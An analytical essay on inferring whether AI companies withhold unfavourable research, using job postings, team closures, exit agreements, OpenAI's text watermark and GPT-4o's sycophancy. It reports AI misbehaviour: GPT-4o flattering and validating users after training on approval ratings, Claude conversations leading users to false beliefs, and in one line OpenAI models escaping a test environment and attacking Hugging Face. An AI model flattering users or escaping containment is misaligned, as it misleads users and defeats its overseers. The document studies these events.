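Anthropic published two studies in 2026 with findings that most companies would be reluctant to announce. One of them, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, hand their moral judgments over to the AI, or act against their own values. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the rest on a four-level scale. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

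The study found a severe risk of false beliefs in 0.076% of conversations. About 270 conversations (0.018%) showed signs that the user had already acted against their own values. Some users had sent messages drafted by Claude and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true number is probably higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

Two other findings reflect worse on Anthropic. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk, so a company that trains its models to please users could make the problem worse. These risks also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations on which users left feedback, especially after May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any model, and they note that the mix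 of people leaving feedback may have changed. If Anthropic had wanted only to reassure people, it could have published the small percentages and left out both findings.

The other study was a randomized trial by Shen and Tamkin on whether AI help stops programmers from learning. Anthropic recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers, had them write code with a Python library that was new to them, and gave some of them an AI assistant. On a quiz shortly afterwards, those who used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest difference on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this could have been chance. The trial was small and did not test whether the difference lasts. People who mainly asked the assistant to explain concepts did much better than those who let it write everything, but participants chose how to use it, rather than being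 assigned a method.

These studies make it less likely that Anthropic suppresses every unfavourable finding about its users, but they don't show that it publishes them all. The coding trial also concerns AI assistants in general, and bad news does less harm to a company when it applies to the whole industry. A finding that Claude was worse for its users than ChatGPT would be a much harder test of Anthropic's willingness to publish.

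The closest equivalent from another developer is a pair of studies on emotional use of ChatGPT that OpenAI published with MIT in March 2025. One analysed how people used the product and the other was a controlled experiment. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the researchers surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. In *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*, Cathy Mengying Fang, one of the researchers, cautions that the experiment had no comparison group of people who didn't use chatbots, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT more makes people lonelier or lonely people use it more.

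The New York Times also reports that OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT until then. If so, anyone who had accused the company a year earlier of hiding such research would have been wrong. Once OpenAI did study this attachment, it published an unfavourable result.

The companies' studies only partly overlap. OpenAI studied loneliness and dependence, while Anthropic looked for regret and false beliefs in conversations. Sharma and colleagues call their work the first large-scale analysis of its kind, which suggests that in January 2026 they knew of no equivalent from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or Meta. A search for newer equivalents needs to cover several terms, such as attachment, reliance and deskilling, because developers name these effects differently.

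Outsiders can also infer more from a rival's silence when a study needs data that only developers have. The coding trial needed 52 volunteers and an online coding platform, and academics have run similar experiments. If another developer hasn't published one, it may have thought academics were already studying the question well enough. The conversation study needed a developer's own logs. Sharma and colleagues also published the prompts they used to classify conversations, so another developer could adapt them to its own users with modest effort. Silence on that question is harder to justify, and gets harder to justify each year.

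### Google DeepMind's publication rules

Even a study that a company plans to publish can look missing to outsiders until it comes out. OpenAI's researchers did much of their work on emotional attachment in autumn 2024 but didn't release it until March 2025. Google DeepMind has reportedly made such delays a policy.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing. Researchers now needed several approvals to release a paper, and some papers had to wait six months, according to Investing.com's summary, *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). *On closed-door AI safety research* explains that the embargo applied to generative AI papers the company considered "strategic". The Financial Times had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions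 threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says that Google DeepMind blocked papers containing sensitive information about its Gemini models and comparisons that made Gemini look bad. If that is accurate, the comparisons were suppressed studies, because DeepMind withheld them over their findings. DeepMind also reportedly blocked some papers on the weaknesses of other developers' models, to avoid seeming hostile. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* names OpenAI's models among them. This suggests that looking better than its rivals was not DeepMind's only concern.

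DeepMind told the Financial Times that it remained committed to advancing AI research while balancing strategic and competitive interests. ITdaily reports that the company said it still shares a lot of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed. That acknowledgement supports the claim that DeepMind introduced stricter rules. The claim that DeepMind used them against unflattering results depends on the scientists' accounts, most of which readers can't check.

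A policy like this would be hard to detect by looking for an imbalance. If DeepMind withholds both the papers in which Gemini does worse than a rival and some that expose a rival's flaws, it will publish few comparisons, but they won't necessarily be one-sided. Such a gap would also be less unusual than it once was. Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* reported in January 2026 that AI companies were withholding research they might otherwise have shared.

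Delaying papers and permanently withholding them affect publication counts differently over time. Suppose a laboratory finishes ten papers a month and starts holding each one for six months. It publishes nothing for half a year, then ten papers a month again. The yearly count falls from 120 to 60 in the first year and returns to 120 in the second. If it stays at 60, the delay can't explain it, and the laboratory is either writing fewer papers or not releasing some of them.

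Publication delays also affect what outsiders can infer about individual risks. If a company holds every study of a certain kind for six months, then five months after a product's release it will be silent about the product's risks whether or not it has studied them. Its silence has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it gives outsiders no evidence either way. The ratio starts to fall only after six months, or later if the study took several months to run. By then the company may have replaced the model, in which case the paper will describe a product that few people still use.

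## Job postings, staff moves and disbanded teams

A company that publishes nothing about a risk may still have to advertise for people to study it, and outsiders can follow those people's careers. Researchers list their jobs on their CVs, put their names on papers and sometimes explain in public why they left. A company controls this record less than its own publications. But the record mostly shows who worked on a risk and seldom shows what they found.

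### Job postings

In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to run its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to track capabilities that could cause severe harm (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI cited cybersecurity and users' mental health. In February 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reported that the job went to Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic.

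An outsider would have learned little about hidden research from the posting, because OpenAI was already publishing on both subjects. It had released a study with MIT of emotional reliance on ChatGPT nine months earlier. By the time it announced Scandinaro's hiring, it had also disclosed that a new coding model rated "high" in its cybersecurity tests. It disclosed more later in 2026. For example, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* reports OpenAI's statement that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the company's highest level of concern for cybersecurity. OpenAI might well have published this regardless of who held the job.

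A job can also change after the company fills it. In 2024, OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, then its head of preparedness, to a role in AI reasoning. The newsletter Obsolete lists persuasion among the risks that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework originally covered, but the second version, from April 2025, dropped it as a tracked category. Someone who joined in 2024 to measure persuasion could have been doing something else a year later. Persuasion tests could have disappeared from OpenAI's system cards even if staff were still running them.

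Some hires are easier to connect to a publication. In October 2024, OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, took over its economic research. Eleven months later, he and several colleagues published *How People Use ChatGPT*, which drew on the company's own chat data. The paper describes what people use ChatGPT for, which is useful background on economic disruption, but it does not measure whether anyone lost a job. Anthropic hired Kyle Fish in 2024 to study whether AI models might have welfare that matters morally, and its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 included a welfare assessment. An outsider who saw either hire and predicted a publication would have been right within a year.

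These examples are biased towards success, because a hire that led to an unpublished study would not appear among them. A posting is weaker evidence of a study than a hire is. As an invented example, suppose companies fill 80% of such posts, 60% of the people they hire end up working on the advertised question, and half of those complete a study within 18 months. Then 24% of postings lead to a study. The figure rises to 30% if an outsider learns that somebody took the job, and to 50% if that person is clearly still working on the question. It is therefore worth checking what happened after a posting appeared.

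The wording of an advertisement also matters. One for "a researcher with experience of surveys" could be for a product team that wants to know whether users like a new button. One seeking someone to "continue our two-year study of heavy users" is much stronger evidence, because it describes a study already under way. Most advertisements fall between these extremes. Companies may also exaggerate a job's safety content to attract applicants who care about safety.

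Economists use job postings to estimate investments that companies don't disclose. In *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) used postings to identify the skills that go with AI work, then counted the employees whose résumés listed those skills. The second step measured whom companies employed rather than whom they wanted to hire. This method works for comparing many firms because mistakes about individual jobs partly cancel out. An outsider trying to find one study at one company can't rely on that averaging, but could borrow the second step and look for employees instead of job postings.

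### Fewer papers after a move to industry

Most researchers publish less after moving from a university to an AI company. If a researcher who has written often about persuasion makes that move and stops publishing, this does not by itself show that the company is suppressing her work.

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publication records to US Census employment data for 42,000 AI researchers. It compared researchers who moved from universities to industry with researchers who moved between universities, matched by field, age and year. Both groups had been willing to change jobs, so they were more alike than movers and non-movers would be. Three years after the move, those in industry were publishing 64% fewer papers a year relative to the comparison group, and their chance of publishing anything in a given year had fallen by 30 percentage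 points. Their patents had risen by 530%, from a low base.

In 2019, 68% of the AI researchers in the data worked in industry, but industry produced only about 32% of AI papers. Taken at face value, those shares imply that the average industry researcher published about a fifth as much as the average university researcher.

*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki et al., 2025) found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry, and that their work tended to become less novel and less influential afterwards. This can happen without a company suppressing anything, since its researchers' careers often don't depend on publishing.

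A fall in one person's output is weak evidence. A better test would look at how that person's output on each topic changed after the move, and compare it with the change for people who moved at about the same time.

| Papers | Three years before the move | Three years after |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher, on persuasion | 6 | 0 |
| The researcher, on other topics | 6 | 3 |
| Others who joined the same company, on persuasion | 12 | 0 |
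| Others who joined the same company, on other topics | 20 | 8 |
| People who joined other companies, on persuasion | 15 | 6 |
| People who joined other companies, on other topics | 25 | 9 |

Everyone who joined this company has stopped publishing on persuasion, which is unusual. The subject has not gone out of fashion, since people who joined other companies still publish on it. The researcher also still publishes on other topics, so she has not become a manager or lost interest in writing papers.

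The comparison with colleagues matters because one person writes so few papers. If the researcher's output on persuasion fell by the 64% that Akcigit and colleagues found, we would expect her to write about two papers in the three years after her move. If papers arrive at random, she would write none about 12% of the time. The whole group at her company wrote 18 papers on persuasion before moving, so after the same fall we would expect six or seven, and the chance of none would be roughly one in 650.

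That calculation depends heavily on the normal size of the fall. Akcigit and colleagues studied moves between 2004 and 2018, before the main AI companies had much reason to hide their work on language models. If the normal fall is now 85%, the group's expected output is fewer than three papers, and the chance of it writing none is about 7%. The test therefore needs to compare the group with people who moved in the same years. Coworkers also write papers together, so one cancelled project can remove several people's papers at once. This makes the true chance of no papers higher than either figure.

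Even a clear result would have two possible explanations. The company may have moved all these people to other work, in which case it may not be studying persuasion. Or they may still be studying it without publishing, and there is probably a withheld or unfinished study. Other public records can help show which is right. If the researcher's job title still mentions persuasion and she still gives talks on it, she has probably not changed subject. Patents may also help, since researchers in industry file more of them and the US patent office normally publishes applications after 18 months. An application for a method of detecting when a user has become too attached to a chatbot would suggest that the company had tried to measure attachment.

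Akcigit and colleagues counted all of a person's papers together, so their study does not show whether companies publish less on some topics than on others. That would be hard to find out because, as they explain, most records of where scientists work come from publications, so a scientist who stops publishing drops out of the data. They avoided this problem by using employment records that are closed to most outsiders. A journalist would have to trace people through professional profiles and conference programmes, and would miss some of those who had stopped publishing.

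### OpenAI's disbanded teams

A company that closes a team studying a risk may be trying to stop the research or suppress the results, or it may be reorganising for unrelated reasons. OpenAI disbanded three such teams between May 2024 and February 2026, and whether it has disbanded a fourth is disputed.

| Team | Date | Reason given | What became of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | May 2024 | To integrate the work more closely with other research | OpenAI distributed it among other teams |
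| AGI Readiness | October 2024 | None reported beyond redistributing its staff | Staff joined other teams, and the chief economist took over the economic research |
| Mission Alignment | February 2026 | Its research was "wrapping up" | Its leader became chief futurist and has reportedly since left |
| Preparedness (disputed) | July 2026 | "Streamlining", according to press reports | Senior staff lead separate areas of risk |

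OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. One of the team's leaders, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, left in May 2024. The other, Jan Leike, resigned days later and criticised OpenAI for letting safety "take a backseat to shiny products", as ABC News' *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving* reported. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over the alignment work, then left for Anthropic that August.

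Leike also said that his team had struggled to get computing power. If so, the team most likely never ran some of its studies or had to stop them. He publicly criticized OpenAI's priorities but did not accuse the company of blocking unwelcome findings. OpenAI also published some of the team's work after closing the team. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a paper on a method for interpreting the inner workings of OpenAI's models, came out in June 2024 and listed both Sutskever and Leike as authors. The closure therefore did not mean that OpenAI was burying all of the team's research.

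The AGI Readiness team advised on how OpenAI and society should prepare for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Its leader, Miles Brundage, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving after more than six years and that OpenAI was disbanding the team. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that, in his farewell post, he said the company had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research.

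Brundage's remark is better evidence of withheld work than anything Leike said, because it is about publication. But Brundage did not say OpenAI had blocked a particular finding. In the same post he accepted that some limits on publishing were reasonable for a company and said he had helped write OpenAI's own, but he complained that they had become too much for him. A policy researcher can run into such limits even when no data is being withheld, for example by wanting to recommend a law his employer opposes. Meyer recalls that Altman had earlier rebuked a board member, Helen Toner, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company, which suggests that opinions alone could cause trouble.

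Other details make it less likely that OpenAI was trying to silence Brundage. He thanked Altman for commenting on a draft of the post, and said that OpenAI had offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models. He had not decided whether to accept, because doing so might compromise his independence or appear to. Meyer also suggests that Brundage left for ordinary career reasons. OpenAI had hired senior policy staff who took over parts of his job, and losing the economic research to Chatterji may have finally prompted him to leave. That research continued, though the economist Tom Cunningham later left over its direction.

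OpenAI created the Mission Alignment team in 2024 to keep the development of general AI true to the company's mission of benefiting humanity. The team had seven members when OpenAI dissolved it. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reports that its leader, Joshua Achiam, told the newsletter Platformer that the team's research was "wrapping up". Outsiders can check this explanation more easily than one about efficiency, since finished research normally produces something to publish. If nothing appeared within a year or so, they could reasonably ask what the research had found. But a team with such a broad purpose may have spent much of its time on advice and internal discussion, and never studied any particular risk.

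OpenAI was also cutting back research that had nothing to do with safety. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* (Criddle, 2026) draws on interviews with ten current and former employees. Researchers at OpenAI have to apply to executives for computing credits, and several people said those who did not work on language models were often refused or given too few to test their ideas. The teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected. One person said the company had wound down other projects unrelated to language models. Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, left after executives turned down his requests for more staff and computing power.

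Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this description, saying that long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's computing power and investment. But if the employees are right, the shortage that Leike complained of also affected research outside safety. A company that is moving people and computing power to its main product will close some small teams regardless of what they have found.

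To judge how much the closures mean, outsiders would need to compare them with closures elsewhere in the company. Suppose OpenAI disbanded three of its five safety teams in that period. Safety teams fared much worse than its 30 other research teams if it disbanded three of those, but no worse if it disbanded 18. Outsiders can't make this comparison because OpenAI does not publish a list of its teams. Journalists are also more likely to report the closure of a safety team than of a team working on image compression, so news coverage may exaggerate how much more often safety teams are closed.

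Sometimes outsiders can't be sure that a team has closed. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Dent (2026) was among those who repeated the story, in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. The timing looked bad because a few weeks earlier OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then told The Next Web that it had not disbanded the team. According to a correction that Constantin (2026) added to *OpenAI preparedness team*, both sides agree that senior staff now lead the work on separate subjects and report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain, but they disagree about whether this still counts as a team.

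Outsiders can learn more by asking who is now responsible for each risk. OpenAI's statement named cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement. It did not mention mental health, which the company had cited eight months earlier when it advertised for a head of preparedness. The spokesperson may have been giving examples, or another team may cover mental health. But when a company divides a team's work by subject, any subject without a leader may go unstudied, even if nobody decided to avoid it.

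One argument for breaking up safety teams is that researchers who see a model only at the end of its development arrive too late to influence most decisions about it. Tom's Guide explains that researchers who work alongside the developers may notice problems earlier, although a separate team may find it easier to oppose a release. In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under a new vice-president of research and safety, Mia Glaese. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the second time in less than two years that the company had made safety staff report to a research leader. Such a change may increase or reduce safety research. It also makes the research harder to follow from outside, because there is no longer a separate team whose papers outsiders can count.

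Closing a team makes stopped studies more likely. A group that has worked for two years usually has drafts and half-finished experiments, and its members may have no time for them in their new jobs. After a closure, an outsider should therefore think it somewhat more likely that unpublished work exists, and much less likely that the company will start new work on the subject. Neither change helps much in judging whether the findings were bad.

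### What people publish after they leave

Departures are even harder to interpret than closures, because people leave jobs for many reasons. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in August 2024 that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within months. These departures should not count as a dozen or more separate signs of trouble, because many of these people knew each other and shared the same worries about the company's direction. OpenAI was also losing senior people from other parts of the company, including Mira Murati, its chief technology officer.

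A departure can be misleading evidence that a company suppressed research. In February 2026, the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, who had studied how Claude might harm its users, resigned from Anthropic with a two-page letter that mentioned "pressures to set aside what matters most". Whatever those pressures were, they had not prevented the publication of *Who's in Charge?*, a study of Claude's conversations that Anthropic had released only weeks earlier with Sharma as lead author. An outsider who didn't know about that study could easily have suspected that Anthropic had blocked his results.

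Andrea Vallone's departure from OpenAI is more ambiguous. She led research on how its models should behave, and joined Anthropic in January 2026. Two people familiar with her exit told Criddle that OpenAI had given her the "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. This could mean that the problem was too hard, that she had too few resources, or that the company would not accept her solutions. OpenAI had already published its estimate of how many users showed signs of heightened attachment, so it had not ignored the subject. An outsider could watch whether OpenAI updates that estimate now that she has gone, and whether she publishes anything similar at Anthropic.

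A paper that someone publishes soon after leaving a company can be much more informative than the departure itself. It shows what the person was working on, and readers can judge whether the company would have found it unwelcome. The best-known example is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which Timnit Gebru wrote with the linguist Emily Bender and others while co-leading Google's AI ethics team.

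In November 2020, Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its employees. She replied that she would arrange a date to leave unless Google met certain conditions, including telling her who had reviewed the paper and what they had said. Google answered that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, but Gebru says Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, gave the company's account in an email to staff. He said the authors had shared the paper only a day before the deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and that it ignored too much relevant research. He wrote that it discussed the environmental impact of large models without considering newer, more efficient ones, and raised concerns about bias without considering recent work on reducing it. Employees who supported Gebru replied that Google often approved papers at short notice.

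Outsiders had two incompatible accounts of the resignation, but from March 2021 they could also read the published paper. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued that ever larger language models consume a great deal of energy, absorb prejudice from unchecked text, and produce fluent writing that people mistake for understanding. It drew mainly on published research and did not report secret tests of Google's products. Google had tried to keep its employees' names off the paper, but the paper gave no sign that the company was hiding data about these risks.

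Readers could also check Dean's criticisms against the text, though cautiously, since it may have been revised after Google's review. They could not tell from the paper why Google had objected. The paper's conclusions were awkward for a company that was building language models into its search engine, but a reviewer with no commercial interest might have made the same criticisms.

In December 2020, Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics, and that a manager had told researchers working on a different paper to "take great care to strike a positive tone". This makes it more likely that Google cared about the conclusions of Gebru's paper as well as its quality. But Reuters relied on internal documents and interviews with staff, and nobody could have learned about the extra review or the manager's instruction from Gebru's departure or her paper.

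Silence after a departure is weak evidence that the person had nothing to publish. A researcher whose study depends on private chat logs can't take the study with her when she leaves. She might write about the same subject using other data, or write nothing. The Gebru case was unusually easy to follow because she had finished the paper, had co-authors at a university, and had used material that was already public. Sharma said he planned to study poetry. Brundage founded an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies, which fits his complaint about publishing limits but does not reveal an unpublished OpenAI study.

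### What exit agreements hide

People who leave a company may also have promised not to talk. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company for life and from revealing that the agreement existed. Employees who refused could lose their vested equity, shares they had already earned, which were often worth more than everything else they owned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, expecting to lose his. After the report, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision. The company then told former employees that it would not enforce the ban on criticism, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other.

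Agreements that stop leavers from criticising a company make their silence almost meaningless as evidence. Suppose that, if free to do so, 30% of leavers who knew of a suppressed study would criticise the company in public, compared with 10% of other leavers. A leaver's silence is then weak evidence that there is no suppressed study, with a likelihood ratio of 70 ÷ 90, or about 0.78. If an agreement cuts the two figures to 3% and 1%, the ratio rises to 0.98, and silence is practically useless as evidence. Outsiders therefore had little reason to be reassured by how few former OpenAI employees complained before May 2024.

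The agreements also distort comparisons between companies. If one company makes departing employees promise not to criticise it and another does not, the second will attract more public complaints even if it treats its researchers better. To compare them, an outsider has to find out what people signed, which is difficult when the agreement is secret.

OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement terms that forbade former employees to criticise the company, but it kept their confidentiality terms in place. Those terms forbid them to disclose what they learned there, which may include the results of an unpublished study or the fact that it took place. A former employee can therefore say that her team lacked computing power or that the company reviewed papers too strictly, but she may not be able to say that a particular experiment found something alarming. Leike and Brundage both made only general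 complaints of this sort, and they would probably have done so whether or not they knew of a suppressed study.

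## Mentions of unreleased studies and outside studies that repeat them

Job titles and farewell posts can show that someone worked on a risk, but sometimes a company leaves evidence of a particular study. It may mention the study in a document about something else, or publish a figure it could only have got by measuring. It may also change a product in a way that makes sense only if it found something, or respond to an outside study by saying it already had the same result. For each kind of evidence, the table gives an invented example involving the companion-chatbot company described earlier, and one way it could mislead an outsider.

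| Trace | Invented example | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A mention in a company document | A privacy notice lists "our survey of heavy users" among the uses of customer data. | The company planned the survey and wrote the notice, but never ran it. |
| A figure that only measurement could produce | An executive tells a conference that 4% of users chat for more than three hours a day. | The figure comes from billing data, and nobody has looked at how those users are doing. |
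| A product change that presupposes a finding | The app starts suggesting a break after 90 minutes. | A competitor added the same reminder, and the company copied it. |
| A claim to have known already | A university links the chatbot to loneliness, and the company says this matches its own data. | The "data" are a dozen messages to the support desk. |

A public mention of an unreleased study is better evidence that the study exists than a job advertisement is, because companies without a study rarely publish anything that looks like a mention of one. Suppose 10% of companies that have studied a risk mention the study publicly, and 0.2% of companies that haven't studied it publish something that looks like such a mention. The mention is then 50 times as likely at a company with a study, so someone who had put the chance of a study at 20% should raise it to 93%.

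The traces are much weaker evidence of motive. An employee who mentions a study in passing is usually not thinking about why it never came out. A mention may even be slight evidence against suppression, because people who want to bury a study have a reason to keep it out of other documents. Suppose companies mention suppressed studies half as often as other withheld studies. Someone who thinks a third of withheld studies are suppressed should then estimate a one-in-five chance that a withheld study the company has mentioned was suppressed.

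### OpenAI's text watermark

A watermark lets a language model's developer recognise text the model wrote. The model writes by repeatedly drawing the next word, or part of a word, at random from a weighted list. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson explains that the scheme he designed at OpenAI in 2022 replaces some of this randomness with numbers generated from a secret key. Certain combinations of words then appear more often, and anyone with the key can test a passage for them without seeing the prompt. Readers should notice no loss of quality, because the model was already choosing at random among good options.

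The risk in this case is that people pass off ChatGPT's writing as their own, for example in school essays. OpenAI had a possible remedy, and the unreleased studies were about how well it worked and what people thought of it.

OpenAI mentioned some of this work in a March 2024 case study for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, about how it planned to identify images from its DALL·E model (OpenAI, 2024). In the background section, OpenAI wrote that it had hired a researcher in 2022 to work on text watermarking and had commissioned a 2023 poll of 18,000 people in nine countries about disclosing and detecting AI-generated content. It did not give the poll's results or say whether the researcher had built anything. An attentive reader could have been almost certain that the poll existed, since OpenAI gave the number of respondents. The hire showed only that OpenAI was interested in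 a watermark, although Aaronson had already given many talks about his scheme.

Five months later, The Wall Street Journal reported much of the rest, citing internal documents and people familiar with the project. According to the report's opening, quoted in OODA Loop's *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*, OpenAI had debated the project for about two years and had been ready to release it for about one. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has built a text watermarking method to detect ChatGPT-written content* reports that the tool was 99.9% effective, according to internal documents.

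The Journal also described two surveys from April 2023, in a passage that Willison (2024) quotes. In a survey that OpenAI commissioned, people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by a margin of four to one. In a survey of ChatGPT users, 69% thought cheating detection technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't.

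The worldwide survey is probably the poll of 18,000 people, since OpenAI commissioned both in the same year and both were international. In its case study, OpenAI did not mention the survey of its own users, which contained the result that was awkward for its business. A company that mentions one study may therefore have others that it had less reason to talk about.

OpenAI acknowledged the watermark on August 4, 2024, in an update to its *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It described the method as highly accurate and effective even against local changes such as paraphrasing. But it said people could easily get round it by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character between words and then deleting those characters. Its research also suggested that a watermark could affect some groups more than others, for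 example by stigmatising non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid. OpenAI had prioritised images and audio, which it said were widely considered riskier.

The company also pointed out that even a low false positive rate produces many false positives across a large volume of text. If a detector wrongly flags one human-written essay in a thousand, schools that check ten million such essays will have 10,000 false accusations.

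These are respectable reasons for not releasing a tool, but OpenAI did not mention that many of its users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it added a watermark. Aaronson writes that the company's leaders decided against the watermark mostly because they feared that customers would dislike it and leave for a competitor. He was well placed to know, since he had worked with Hendrik Kirchner, who implemented and tested the scheme at OpenAI. Aaronson invented the scheme and might be inclined to play down its technical faults, but he admits that users can remove the watermark with a little extra work.

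OpenAI's later conduct gives outsiders more evidence. Information Age reports that EU rules have required AI providers to make all but very short generated text detectable since August 2, 2026, and that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have agreed to them. In October, OpenAI announced a text watermark in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. Rijo (2026) explains in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that ChatGPT will add the watermark by default only in the EU. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can turn it on anywhere, and only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector.

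We would expect this from a company that feared losing customers, since its main rivals have the same duty in the EU. It also fits OpenAI's stated reason for starting in one region, to learn from real-world use. The technical weaknesses can't have ruled out a release altogether. According to Aaronson, Google had already put a similar watermark into all its Gemini text models, although it severely restricted who could detect it.

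The same weaknesses remained in 2026, and this time OpenAI published figures for them. When the detector was set to wrongly flag about 1% of unwatermarked text, it found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and 95% of passages twice as long. Detection fell to 17% when a quarter of the words changed. Nobody could have predicted that figure from OpenAI's 2024 statement that its method was effective against local tampering. The earlier method may have been more robust, or OpenAI may have tested it on longer passages or lighter edits. Outsiders would need the earlier test results to find out, and to interpret the 99.9% figure.

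None of OpenAI's unreleased studies clearly meets the definition of a suppressed study. The watermark tests went well, although publishing them would have made it harder to justify withholding the tool. The user survey was bad news for the watermark rather than for ChatGPT's safety, and companies seldom publish their market research. OpenAI seems to have withheld the tool at least partly for commercial reasons, but this doesn't show that it withheld the studies for the same reasons.

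### What a published figure or a product change implies

A single published number can show that a company made several measurements. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that an early version of its image classifier recognised about 98% of images from DALL·E 3. The classifier wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of images not made by AI, and flagged between 5% and 10% of images from other developers' models. To get these figures, OpenAI must have collected all three kinds of image. It also reported that compression and cropping had little effect, so it must have altered some images and tested them again.

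A company's figure does not show what else it has studied. OpenAI's estimate of the share of users who show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT implies that OpenAI decided what counts as a sign and looked for it in many conversations. OpenAI could probably have used the same data to work out whether the share is higher among teenagers or among people who use ChatGPT late at night, but the estimate does not show that anyone did. An outsider who wants to know could ask OpenAI for the breakdown by age, which is more useful than asking whether it has "any research on attachment".

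Product changes are harder to interpret, because companies change products for many reasons. In January 2023, OpenAI released a classifier meant to distinguish AI-written text from human writing, and it withdrew the tool that July. Its case study cited feedback about the tool's low accuracy and OpenAI's own concern that people were using it to make serious decisions despite the stated limitations. An outsider who inferred from the withdrawal that an internal study had shown the tool to be useless might have been wrong, because complaints from teachers could have been enough to prompt it. OpenAI's text watermark of October 2026 is an even clearer example, since the reason for introducing it was a law, not a new discovery.

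When a company makes a change a few days after a scandal or a new law, no study is needed to explain it. But if a company makes an expensive change that nobody asked for and its competitors have not made, it probably has some evidence that the change was needed.

### GPT-4o's sycophancy

On Friday, April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

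On May 2, OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but that none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Before this explanation, an outsider might have suspected that OpenAI already had a study showing the danger.

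Before releasing a model update, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experts spend time talking to the model, checked its safety and tried it out on a small number of users. The company had not explicitly asked the experts to look for sycophancy. Some were more concerned about changes in the model's tone and style, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance and mirroring, but had not yet made this research part of its release process. It released the update because the automated tests looked good and the users in the trial seemed to like the model. It later said that releasing it was the wrong decision.

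The user trial was badly suited to catching sycophancy. It relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how much they used the model. Many people like being agreed with, so a more sycophantic model could score better. OpenAI had also begun training the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy. Users' approval therefore probably helped cause the problem and then helped get the update released. A company can have data from millions of conversations but no useful evidence on a particular risk.

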